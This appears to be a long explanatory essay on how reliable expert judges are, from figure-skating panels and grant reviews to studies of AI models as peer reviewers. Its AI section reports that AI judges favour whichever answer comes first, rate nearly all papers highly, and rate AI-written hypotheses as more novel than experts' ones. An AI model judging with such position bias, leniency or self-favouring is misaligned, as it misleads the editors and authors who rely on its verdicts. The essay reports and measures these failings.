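The ordinary mean and the trimmed mean are both 8.50. If a judge who thought the programme was worth 8.25 gives it 10 instead, the ordinary mean rises by 0.19 and the trimmed mean by 0.11. Trimming removes the 10, but the 9.00 it would otherwise have removed now counts. The judge could have raised the trimmed mean by the same amount with a much less conspicuous 9.00.

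Trimming is even less effective when two judges cooperate. If another judge also raises an 8.50 to a 10, the trimmed mean rises by 0.32 in total, almost as much as the 0.36 rise in the ordinary mean.

### Hiding the judges' names

Cooperation between judges was the problem in figure skating at the 2002 Winter Olympics, where a Russian pair beat a Canadian pair by five judges to four. The French judge said she had been pressured to vote for the Russians, allegedly in return for support for French ice dancers. The Canadians also received gold medals afterward.

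In *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (2006), Eric Zitzewitz compared the marks judges gave their compatriots with the marks other judges gave the same performances. Judges in both ski jumping and figure skating favoured their own countries. In ski jumping, the other judges on the panel compensated by giving those athletes lower marks, while in figure skating, judges seemed to trade votes and judge in blocs.

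The way each sport chose its judges may explain part of the difference. More nationalistic judges were less likely to be chosen for Olympic ski jumping, where a central body picked the judges, and more likely to be chosen for skating, where national federations did. Zitzewitz also thought that both sports, especially skating, discarded too many extreme marks. This threw away useful information and may have encouraged vote trading, because a judge whose mark might not count needs allies.

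After the scandal, the International Skating Union (ISU) stopped revealing which judge had given which mark. This was meant to stop judges from selling their votes, because a buyer couldn't check how a judge had voted. It also prevented journalists and researchers from checking the judges.

Zitzewitz got round this in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (2014) by comparing how skaters did with and without a compatriot on the panel. The difference reflects both the compatriot's own favouritism and any votes he or she had traded for. The advantage of having a compatriot on the panel became slightly larger after the reform. The ISU introduced a new scoring system at about the same time, so anonymity may not have caused the increase, but it didn't solve the problem. The ISU made judges' marks public again in 2016.

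Hiding an author's or musician's name from a judge removes information that could bias the verdict. Skating judges who mark anonymously still know who is skating, and their anonymity makes any favouritism harder for the public to see.

Because the judges' names were public, spectators could examine each judge's marks after the ice dance at the Winter Olympics in February 2026. A French couple beat an American one by 1.43 points, and the French judge had put the French free dance almost eight points ahead of the American one. The ISU defended the scoring and said some variation between judges was normal. Finding out whether nationality or taste caused the gap would require comparing the judge's marks with other judges' over many performances, because one judge's marks for two couples are too little evidence.

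### Rating the judges

Hugues Mercier and Sandro Heiniger built a system that does this for the International Gymnastics Federation. They describe it in *Judging the Judges* (2018). It compares each mark with a control score based on the panel's marks, and then allows for how difficult the routine was to judge:

scaled error = (judge's mark − control score) / typical error at that level of performance

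A judge's rating is the square root of the average squared scaled error, where each error is divided by the typical error for a routine of that quality. A lower rating is better. Judges agree more closely about excellent routines than about poor ones, so without the scaling, judges who happened to get weaker gymnasts would look less accurate. If the typical error is 0.15 points for an excellent routine and 0.30 for a poor one, a judge who is 0.30 points out has a scaled error of 2 on the excellent routine and 1 on the poor one.

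Mercier and Heiniger found large differences between the best and worst judges in accuracy and in how much they favoured their compatriots. When they applied the method to seven other sports, dressage was the only one in which judges didn't agree more about the best performances than about others. This suggested to them that dressage judges disagreed about what a good performance was.

The federation can use such ratings to choose judges for major competitions. But a control score that comes from other judges isn't ground truth. If the rest of the panel overrates a famous gymnast, the one judge who doesn't will get the worst rating.

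Automated aids can provide a more independent check, at least on the measurable parts. Gymnastics uses a Fujitsu system that tracks a gymnast's body in three dimensions and compares the joint angles with the rulebook. Officials first used it at the 2019 world championships, and by 2023 it covered every apparatus. It can help judges decide whether a gymnast held a position at the required angle, but people still had to decide what that angle should be and how many tenths of a point to deduct for missing it.

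## What the institutions share and where they differ

Each row of this table gives the most informative agreement figure for that institution.

| Institution | What it judges | Best agreement figure | Does the truth arrive? | Who pays the judge? | Can the loser appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals | Manuscripts | Kappa 0.17 and intraclass correlation 0.34 between referees | Sometimes, years later | Usually nobody | Mostly by trying another journal |
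| Machine-learning conferences | Papers | Kappa about 0.35 between committees | Sometimes, years later | Nobody | Rebuttal before the decision, then another venue |
| Grant panels | Research plans | Reliability of one review 0.18–0.34 | Partly for funded projects, hardly ever for rejected ones | The funder | Mostly by applying again |
| Appeal courts | Other judges' decisions | None for appeals; 50 trial judges split over prison in 16 of 20 cases | Rarely, as with DNA tests | The state | To a higher court, which may refuse |
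| Licensing boards | People | None for verdicts; states' rates of serious discipline differ tenfold | Only across many patients | The state | By retaking the exam or going to court |
| Credit raters | Borrowers | Correlation above 0.9 between Moody's and S&P | Yes, across many bonds | Usually the borrower | By hiring another agency |
| Pollution auditors in Gujarat | Factory emissions | Auditors passed 93% of plants on particles; 41% of rechecked readings were legal | Yes, from a recheck | The factory, before the reform | By hiring another auditor, before the reform |
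| Online raters | Sellers and products | None standard; stars picked the better-tested product 57% of the time | Only for what a laboratory can test | Usually nobody | Rarely |
| Wine competitions | Wines | About 10% of judges kept the same wine within one medal group | No | The organiser, if anyone | By entering another competition |
| Orchestra auditions | Musicians | Intraclass correlation between one musician's results 0.33 in first rounds, 0.05 later | No | The orchestra | By auditioning elsewhere |
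| Judged sports | Performances | None that covers all sports | Only for the measured parts | The sport's organisers | Rarely |

The agreement figures can't be ranked, because they measure different things. The two NeurIPS committees of 2021 reviewed the same papers and had a kappa of 0.35 for their decisions but a correlation of 0.59 for their average scores. Credit ratings also range from the safest governments to companies near default, so rating agencies can agree more easily than reviewers judging 25 good grant applications.

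Outside the courts, people who receive an unfavourable decision can seldom get its reasoning reviewed, so most seek a new decision from someone else. The verdicts of credit raters and pollution auditors are the ones most reliably shown to be right or wrong, yet both groups skewed them in favour of the people who paid them.

### Where experts become good judges

Psychologists long disagreed about how good experts are. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, traced the disagreement to which experts each group studied. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had studied experts in fields like physics, where the subject matter is stable. Shanteau thought experts do better when they judge things rather than behaviour, when similar cases recur, when they can break a problem into parts, and when they learn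 how their earlier judgments turned out.

His good performers included livestock judges, grain inspectors and accountants. Court judges, college admissions officers and personnel selectors were among the poor ones. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists, because they do some of their tasks well and others badly. For example, an auditor may be skilled with unpaid invoices but poor at spotting fraud.

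Kahneman and Klein (2009) reached a similar view in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, although Kahneman had studied errors of judgment and Klein the skill of fire commanders. They agreed that people develop reliable intuition only if their field has regular cues to learn and they get long practice with quick, clear feedback. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing an infection before the blood tests turned positive. Stock pickers have no such cues, because the price already reflects public information.

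An expert's confidence is a poor guide to which kind of expert they are. As a young assessor in the Israeli army, Kahneman felt sure he could predict how officer candidates would do. He remained just as sure after results from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless.

By these standards, referees and grant reviewers are badly placed because they seldom learn whether they were right. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician who had hunches about which patients were about to get typhoid and checked by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands, so he infected patients and his predictions came true. An editor at a famous journal has a milder version of this problem if the journal's fame brings its papers citations that seem to confirm the editor's choices.

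Good conditions for learning don't make a judge honest, however, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat showed.

Wine judges get little useful feedback, since nobody normally tells them when two glasses came from the same bottle. Ashton (2012), in *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, compared them with experts in six other fields, including medicine, auditing and weather forecasting. Wine judges were less consistent with themselves and agreed less with one another. But they still agree to some extent. When four critics scored the same 258 Australian wines, the intraclass correlation was 0.43, so the average of all four had a reliability of 0.75.

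### Rating the judges without an answer key

If nobody knows the right answers, it is also hard to know which judges to trust. Asking their colleagues is the usual solution, but Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, count superior performance that can be reproduced as part of expertise, and a good reputation doesn't guarantee that. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* proposes the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, which needs only a judge's own repeated scores:

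index = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is how much a judge's scores differ between works, and inconsistency is how much they differ when the judge scores the same work again. When a judge scores n works twice each, discrimination is twice the sum of squared distances between each work's average score and the overall average, divided by n − 1. Inconsistency is half the average squared difference between a work's two scores.

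Here three invented judges each mark four essays twice.

| True quality of the essay | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 3 | 8, 9 | 5, 6 |
| 4 | 3, 5 | 6, 7 | 5, 5 |
| 6 | 5, 7 | 4, 5 | 6, 5 |
| 8 | 7, 9 | 2, 3 | 6, 6 |
| Discrimination | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0.33 |
| Inconsistency | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Index | 6.7 | 26.7 | 1.3 |

Judge C rightly scores low on the index, because C looks consistent only by giving every essay a 5 or a 6. But judge B scores far higher than judge A, even though B ranks the essays in exactly the wrong order, perhaps because the better essays were longer and B dislikes long essays. A high index shows that a judge responds consistently to something, but that may not be quality.

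A study of wine judges that UC Davis summarises illustrates this ambiguity. Most of the judges were consistent and gave different wines widely different scores, which is what the index measures. But 64% of them discriminated better among reds than among whites, possibly because they were using colour as a cue. Using colour may have been sensible, since it tends to go with flavour in red wine, but it would raise a judge's score on the index even if it wasn't.

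The index has had mixed results in tests. In one experiment, 12 experienced golfers putted at a target, and researchers calculated the index only from how far each ball rolled. The golfers' ranking on the index correlated at 0.68 with their ranking on accuracy. For 20 students doing mental arithmetic, the correlation was 0.46. But in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had people rate the risk of flying in various weather conditions, and the index didn't significantly separate qualified pilots from student pilots or even from geography students.

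### Which design features have good evidence

Blinding has the best evidence of any feature. Randomised experiments at a computing conference, an ecology journal and a finance journal all found that knowing who the authors were changed reviewers' verdicts. There is much less evidence that blind reviewers choose better work. At the one conference that compared blind and non-blind ratings with later publication, both predicted it about equally well.

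Payment by a third party comes next. S&P raised its ratings once borrowers started paying for them, and false reports fell sharply in Gujarat after reforms that included a central fund to pay the auditors. But the fund was only one of several changes there, and third-party payment helps only if the payer wants accurate verdicts.

Random assignment prevents the kind of shopping that inflates credit ratings, though hardly anyone has tested it by itself. It doesn't make judges more consistent, as the Miami asylum decisions show.

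Checks on evaluators seem to help only if the checks have consequences. In Gujarat, auditors whose readings matched the rechecks earned more. At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, judges could ignore the reviewers' memos, and the checks had no appreciable effect. Both cases are consistent with this explanation, but they differ in too many other ways to prove it.

The evidence for collecting independent scores before a discussion is indirect. Grant panels, conference committees and music listeners all came to agree more within their own group, but not with other groups. Separate scores at least record what each judge thought before hearing the others. Most of this research measures agreement, though, so it can't show how much independent scoring improves accuracy.

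Scoring criteria separately is the feature with the weakest evidence. NIH reviewers score five criteria and still disagree, and ESG raters let their overall opinion of a company influence its scores on particular topics. The best case for separate scoring comes from hiring.

### The remedies in *Noise*

In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend that organisations start with a noise audit, in which many professionals judge the same cases separately. Arbuzov recounts the results at an insurance company. The median difference was 55% between two underwriters' premiums for the same case and 43% between two claims adjusters' assessments, while the executives had expected 10%.

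The book's remedies, which it calls decision hygiene, include:

- collecting independent judgments and averaging them
- splitting a judgment into parts and scoring each before forming an overall view
- holding back information that could colour the verdict
- comparing cases with one another instead of scoring each on an absolute scale
- starting from how similar cases usually turn out
- replacing judgment with a rule or formula where possible.

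The mathematical case for averaging is solid as long as the judges' errors are independent. To support splitting judgments up, Arbuzov cites a 1998 review of hiring research in which structured interviews had a validity of 0.51 and unstructured ones 0.38. Structured interviews usually also ask every candidate the same questions, so separate scoring may explain only part of the difference. Comparing cases with each other also stops scores from drifting upwards together, because not every case can be ranked first.

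Formulas have the most evidence behind them. Kahneman and Klein describe a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula. The formula did better in 63, the experts in 8, and there was no difference in the rest. But building such a formula requires many similar cases and a measurable outcome, which most unverifiable work lacks.

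A formula for judging cases can be built from judges' past verdicts, without data on outcomes. Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and fitted a formula to each clinician's verdicts. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. It used no information the clinician lacked, so its advantage must have come from applying the same weights every time. An institution could build such a formula only if every case comes with the same few measurements. The clinicians worked from 11 test scales, whereas a manuscript's merits are much harder to reduce to numbers. The formula would also reproduce the judges' biases.

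### Averages, vetoes and second chances

Institutions with the same judges can also make different errors if they combine the verdicts differently. Suppose three judges give one proposal 9, 8 and 4, and another 6, 6 and 6. A panel that requires an average of 6.5 funds the first proposal and rejects the second. A panel that lets any judge veto a proposal by scoring it below 5 rejects the first and funds the second. Averaging lets strong support make up for an objection, while vetoes favour work that no judge strongly objects to.

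Arbuzov compares averaging with vetoes in a "decision circuit," a model that follows errors through connected stages of judgment. His simulated employers hire a tenth of their applicants, using either the average score of three interviewers or three interviews in a row, each with a veto. The average applicant would succeed half of the time and the average hire about 80% of the time. Hires chosen by averaging were 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points more likely to succeed, because vetoes depend on the lowest of three noisy scores. But vetoes needed only about 1.45 interviews per applicant instead of three, since the first rejection ends the process.

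When each interviewer was independently biased for or against a group, the most hostile interviewer had the most influence under vetoes. The group got 0.96 times its fair share of jobs under vetoes, compared with 1.07 times under averaging. When all the interviewers favoured the group, it got about 1.6 times its fair share under both systems.

A long chain of stages can also hide a bias, because someone who checks only the final stage may find it nearly fair. Arbuzov simulated six stages that each passed half of the remaining candidates and slightly favoured one group. The gap in pass rates shrank from 6.8 percentage points at the first stage to 1.6 at the last, while the favoured group's share of the survivors rose from 50% to 61%.

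Second chances have the opposite effect of vetoes. Suppose each judge passes 70% of good work and 30% of bad work, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Good work that passes | Bad work that passes |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 70% | 30% |
| Two judges, both must approve | 49% | 9% |
| Two judges, either can approve | 91% | 51% |

The second rule applies to doctors, who have to pass every part of the licensing exam. Something closer to the third applies to authors who can resubmit elsewhere, wine producers looking for a gold medal, and banks looking for an AAA rating. Because authors can resubmit, journals as a whole publish more good papers, and more bad ones, than any one journal's rejections suggest.

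### What the verdict is for

Low reliability does the most harm when an institution's main purpose is to find quality. An investor has no use for a rating that doesn't predict default, and a wine medal means little if another glass of the same wine would not have won it.

Other institutions have to reach a decision even if there is no right answer. A court must end a dispute, and a medical board must settle whether a doctor is to blame for a patient's injury. Conferences and funders must choose because places and money are limited. A lottery can ration these even though it has no reliability, and funders in New Zealand and Britain already use one to choose among proposals that pass a quality check.

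This is a reasonable defence of some unreliable judges, but it has limits. An unreliable panel can still favour famous names while choosing almost at random among everyone else, so it isn't a fair lottery. Discipline deters bad doctors only if they expect it to depend on what they do. And people accept a court's decision partly because they believe it depends on their case. The Miami asylum judges did settle their cases, but an applicant who learned how much their grant rates differed would have good reason to feel cheated. There may be no correct length for a criminal sentence, so treating similar cases alike is a large part of what a court can do well in sentencing.

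Problems also arise when people use a verdict for something it wasn't designed to do. A conference with room for a quarter of its submissions has to reject many borderline papers, but universities may read the list of accepted papers as a list of the best ones. Regulators tied capital requirements to credit ratings, which gave insurers a reason to want high ratings. *eLife* tried publishing papers without a pass mark and lost its impact factor. The Swiss funder's method avoids some of this confusion because it separates proposals that reviewers could clearly rank from those decided by chance.

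## AI systems as reviewers: what has been measured

AI models are easier to test as reviewers than people, because a model can review the same manuscript ten times without remembering it. Testing is also cheap. The 23,652 AI reviews in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cost about $1,380, or 5.8 cents each. But the results go out of date quickly because companies replace their models every few months.

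### Reviews that beat paid experts

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with unusually good human ones. These came from rapidPeer, a service at Harvard's social science institute that pays outside experts to comment on a paper before its author submits it to a journal. The experts had written 134 reviews of 124 manuscripts since 2019. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

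Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under the same guidelines as the experts, and again with a custom prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, then judged each AI review against the human one:

1. GPT-5.5 read the manuscript and decided which of seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources, applied to it.
2. It compared the two reviews overall, without the manuscript, and then in each of those areas.
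3. It did this again with the reviews in the opposite order, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

The third step matters because AI judges can favour whichever text comes first. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7, a recent model, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when two answers swapped places.

King and Worthington's own summary reports that the AI review ranked higher than the human review in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the area. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that in a later check, GPT-5.5 was also given the manuscript and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. The AI reviews cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

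An AI judge may favor AI reviews because of their prose style. According to Turner (2026) in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, King and Worthington tested this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, and the AI reviews kept their advantage. They also asked three former journal editors, who didn't know that AI had written any of the reviews, to compare them. The editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. This is the most convincing evidence, but all 30 judgments covered the same ten pairs.

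The study is better evidence about advice to authors than about decisions on papers. Under the rapidPeer guidelines, reviewers should be comprehensive and helpful, and should not focus on whether the paper suits a particular journal. A model can easily produce a long list of sensible suggestions, but an editor mostly needs to know whether any of the problems is fatal. Turner also distinguishes advice from decisions, and would leave the decision to publish to an accountable person.

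Earlier comparisons had more mixed results. King and Worthington cite a 2026 study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, two editors of a cardiology journal compared reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing who had written each review, and rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

### Rating one criticism at a time

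A review can be impressive as a whole and still contain many bad points, so Kim, Yoon and colleagues split reviews into single criticisms in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (May 2026). Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. They judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether a correct one was significant, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

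On a measure that combined the three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, while the top-rated of up to three human referees for each paper scored 48.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were statistically indistinguishable from the top-rated referee. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than these referees did, but their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported.

However, the format helped the AI reviewers. Their criticisms came with quotations as evidence, whereas the referees had written ordinary reports for an editor. The AI reviewers also had a limit of five criticisms per paper and averaged 4.2. Human reviews averaged 8.8, and someone who lists everything will include more trivial points. If the combined score is the share of criticisms that pass all three tests, an AI review of average length contains about 2.5 good criticisms (0.600 × 4.2) and a human one about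 4.2 (0.482 × 8.8). This may be why GPT-5.2 did less well when whole reviews were compared. It matched or beat the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers, according to the project's page, *CMU Paper Reviewer*.

About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer of the paper had mentioned. Kim and colleagues also found 16 weaknesses that recurred in AI reviews but not in human ones. Three of these accounted for most of the incorrect criticisms: the models lacked knowledge of a subfield's conventions, lost track of material spread across long papers and supplementary files, or treated minor issues as serious.

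### An AI review for every paper

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial in real use, at AAAI-26, an AI conference that reviewed papers between August and November 2025. Each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review got one AI review, clearly labelled and without scores or recommendations, alongside at least two human reviews. The system used an unnamed frontier model with a code interpreter and web search. It criticised each paper in five stages, checked its own draft and wrote a final version. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

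The organisers then surveyed authors, reviewers and the senior researchers who oversee them. Respondents rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. The table shows some of the gaps between the ratings, which were given on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement about the review | AI average minus human average |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
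| Raises points not considered before | +0.61 |
| Is thorough | +0.48 |
| Makes wrong or unhelpful suggestions | +0.11 |
| Contains technical errors | +0.22 |
| Overemphasises minor issues | +0.38 |

The survey drew 5,834 responses, a small share of the people involved, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. Respondents also knew which review was the AI's. Authors were more enthusiastic than reviewers, perhaps partly because the AI review had no score and so couldn't directly lead to their paper's rejection.

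Among reviewers and their supervisors, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have had difficulty catching, but 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

### Planted errors again

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in which medical journals' referees had done poorly, this time with AI reviewers. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a wrong sign in a minor term to an abstract that contradicted the paper. Twelve AI reviewers then read the papers. The table shows the percentage of errors in the astrophysics papers that each of eight reviewers caught.

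| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 4 | 13 | 2 | 27 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed prompt | 11 | 58 | 45 | 36 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 9 | 56 | 33 | 49 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 21 | 79 | 55 | 58 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools, detailed prompt | 27 | 91 | 71 | 56 | 61 |
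| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 22 | 80 | 74 | 67 | 61 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 18 | 80 | 76 | 73 | 61 |
| Skepthical (several models with tools) | 47 | 80 | 74 | 82 | 71 |

The choice of model mattered most. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Detailed instructions helped the weaker models a lot but barely helped GPT-5.5. Tools helped where a model couldn't find errors by reading alone. Claude caught 91% of the numerical errors when it could write code to check them, and Skepthical did best on citations because it downloaded the cited papers. Most of the twelve systems had false-positive rates below 10% on clean copies of the papers.

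Zubeldia and colleagues were testing a system they had built, Skepthical, but they stopped changing it before the test papers appeared. It didn't do best in every field. In machine learning, it caught 77% of the errors and GPT-5.5 caught 81%, a difference that chance could explain.

In older studies, human referees caught between 15% and 34% of planted errors. The best AI reviewers appear to do far better on a newer benchmark, but the results are hard to compare because the human studies used medical papers with different kinds of errors, and no people took the new test. The benchmark also suits computers, since tasks such as checking whether percentages add up to more than 100 require more patience than judgment. AI models both planted the errors and decided whether each review had found them, although the researchers limited the possible bias by using a panel of judges from three companies.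 The benchmark deliberately does not test whether reviewers can assess a paper's novelty or importance.

### High marks for nearly everyone

AI models do worse when asked for a verdict. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, from November 2026, six models rated 150 papers. Three models (Jev and Google's Flash and Pro) rated 96% to 99% of the papers a weak accept or better. By comparison, the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4% of its submissions.

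A lenient reviewer is still useful if it gives better papers higher marks. One test is how often a model rates a randomly chosen accepted ICLR 2026 paper above a randomly chosen rejected one. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so 51% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 49%, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. When the study instead used the percentile at which each model placed the paper, the figures rose to 72% and 66%. The models could apparently distinguish better papers somewhat, but their ratings didn't show it because they gave so many papers similar marks.

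The newest models' percentiles may predict human opinion better than another human's ratings do. On 99 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, Claude Opus 5.5's percentiles correlated at 0.44 with the average rating of two human reviewers, while a third human's ratings correlated at 0.23. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the difference just includes zero. A model could also predict reviewers' opinions by sharing their prejudices, so predicting them well does not show that it recognises good work.

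Some models' plain scores are of some use. In *Style over Substance* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the accepted paper higher 71% of the time. That study is mainly about how authors can sway AI reviewers by wording alone.

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (June 2026), Bao, Wu and colleagues tested whether AI turns down weak ideas. AI models proposed hypotheses based on puzzles from recent preprints. The preprints' authors rated the hypotheses, which gave 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a research agent based on OpenAI's o4-mini) rated them too. No judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any criterion. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the AI judges put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores made little difference.

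The AI judges also rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. On a nine-point scale, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI-generated hypotheses an average of 6.67 and the scientists' hypotheses 4.36. Bao and colleagues found no support for that preference in the expert ratings.

A hypothesis is much shorter than a paper and comes without results, so a judge has less evidence to assess. The models were also old by late 2026, and the scientists may have been harsh on ideas that competed with their own. But the generous ratings of ICLR papers came from newer models, so leniency hasn't disappeared.

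AI reviewers both nitpick and give high marks, possibly because models list problems readily but don't weigh them well, so a long list of complaints has little effect on the score. Scores also depend on how the question is posed. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents attempt open research problems, has its AI judges apply a detailed checklist on which one failed item can be enough to reject a submission. Under those rules GPT-6 Astra graded severely, and no submission passed both of the first two checks.

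### The same paper ten times

*56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes an October 2026 study in which University of Auckland researchers had AI models each review 200 ICLR papers ten times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Sol, the most consistent model, gave the same score in all ten reviews for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for only about a third. Scores stayed within one point across all ten runs for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model.

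Voss's claim that even a one-point change on a second reading shows that a reviewer can't do the job is too harsh. Ten identical scores in a row is a demanding standard, and a model that gave every paper its usual score 94.4% of the time would meet it for only about 56% of papers (0.944¹⁰). Two human reviewers of the same ICLR paper commonly differ by two points. A fairer comparison would be with one human rereading the same paper, but that person would remember the first reading.

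AI reviewers can also be consistently wrong. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) ran several models ten times on the same 100 published papers. In one setup, a model gave identical answers all ten times and was correct on 31% of the papers. Across all setups, taking the majority answer from ten runs raised accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points on average. Taking the majority answer reduces random errors, so the small gain means that the models' mistakes were mostly systematic.

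Small inconsistencies can change a verdict. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly more consistent than GPT-6 Astra on individual checklist items, but it gave the same overall grade in all four runs for 57.7% of submissions, compared with 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra. A single item can decide whether a submission passes, and Claude's judgments changed more often on these decisive items. GPT-6 Astra's judgments tended to change on submissions that had already failed for other reasons.

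Replacing the model disrupts reviewing more than rerunning it does. A journal's standards hardly change when one human referee retires, but when a company updates a model, every AI reviewer based on it changes at once. Yang and colleagues point out that if scores then change, the new model may be a better judge or may only have different biases.

### Nine judges and two votes

Having three human referees is useful partly because they notice different things. AI reviewers seem to overlap more. Kim and colleagues compared each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper. They found that 21% of pairs made a similar point when the reviews came from different AI models, compared with 3% when they came from two humans.

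Part of that gap comes from the length of the reviews. Each human criticism can be paired with about 8.8 criticisms in another human's review, and at a match rate of 3.1% per pair, it matches about 0.27 of them on average. Each AI criticism can be paired with only 4.2 in another AI review, but at a match rate of 21%, it matches about 0.88. By this count AI reviewers overlap roughly three times as much as humans, compared with seven times by the rate per pair. Reviewers who give only their five main points may also overlap more than those who list everything. Even so, an author who got three AI reviews would read much of the same advice three times.

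Overlap is harmless if the shared criticisms are right. To find out whether judges share mistakes, researchers need tasks with an answer key. In May 2026 Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors correlated at 0.391 on average. The formula for the effective number of judges then gives

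9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

Adding more models like these could never raise the number above 2.6 (1 / 0.391). The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that nine judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% if they had voted independently. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

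The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.79 effective judges, which implies an error correlation of only about 0.07 for a panel of nine. But the comparison favours people, because Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. If most people make the same mistake about a sentence, the answer key contains that mistake, and any model that gets the sentence right is marked wrong.

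*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) found that AI judges' errors were correlated when they picked the better of two AI answers. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three much stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

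Some of that correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key. If 2% of the labels were wrong, three models that got everything right would appear to make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the result for the ten small models, but those models were wrong more than a third of the time, and a few bad labels would matter more for models that rarely err.

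Asking one model repeatedly is worse still. Yang and colleagues found that errors in repeated votes from the same model had correlations of 0.66 to 0.97. At a correlation of 0.7, five votes provide about as much information as 1.3 independent judges.

The tasks used by Kohli and by Hossain and colleagues are simpler than peer review. AI reviewers can go wrong in many more ways on a real paper, so their errors might overlap less, or they might overlap more if the models learned the same fashions from the same published papers. The overlap that Kim and colleagues found suggests that correlated errors carry over to peer review to some extent, but nobody has measured how correlated AI reviewers' errors are on whole papers.

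### From a better review to a better system

Replacing the human reviewers on a panel with copies of an AI can make the panel worse, even if the AI catches more errors than any one of them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each human catches 30% of a paper's errors and the AI catches 60%. Suppose also that humans miss errors independently of one another and of the AI, while copies of the AI all miss the same ones.

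| Panel | Errors that at least one reviewer catches |
|---|---|
| Three humans | 66% |
| One AI | 60% |
| Three AIs | 60% |
| One AI and two humans | 80% |

Replacing all three human reviewers with AIs lowers the share of errors caught, but replacing only one raises it a lot. The actual gaps would be smaller, because real humans also share some blind spots and different AI models don't share all of theirs. With a good enough AI reviewer, three AIs would catch more errors than three humans. The mixed panel would still do better than either, as long as the humans caught some of what the AI missed and the editor could tell their good criticisms from their bad ones.

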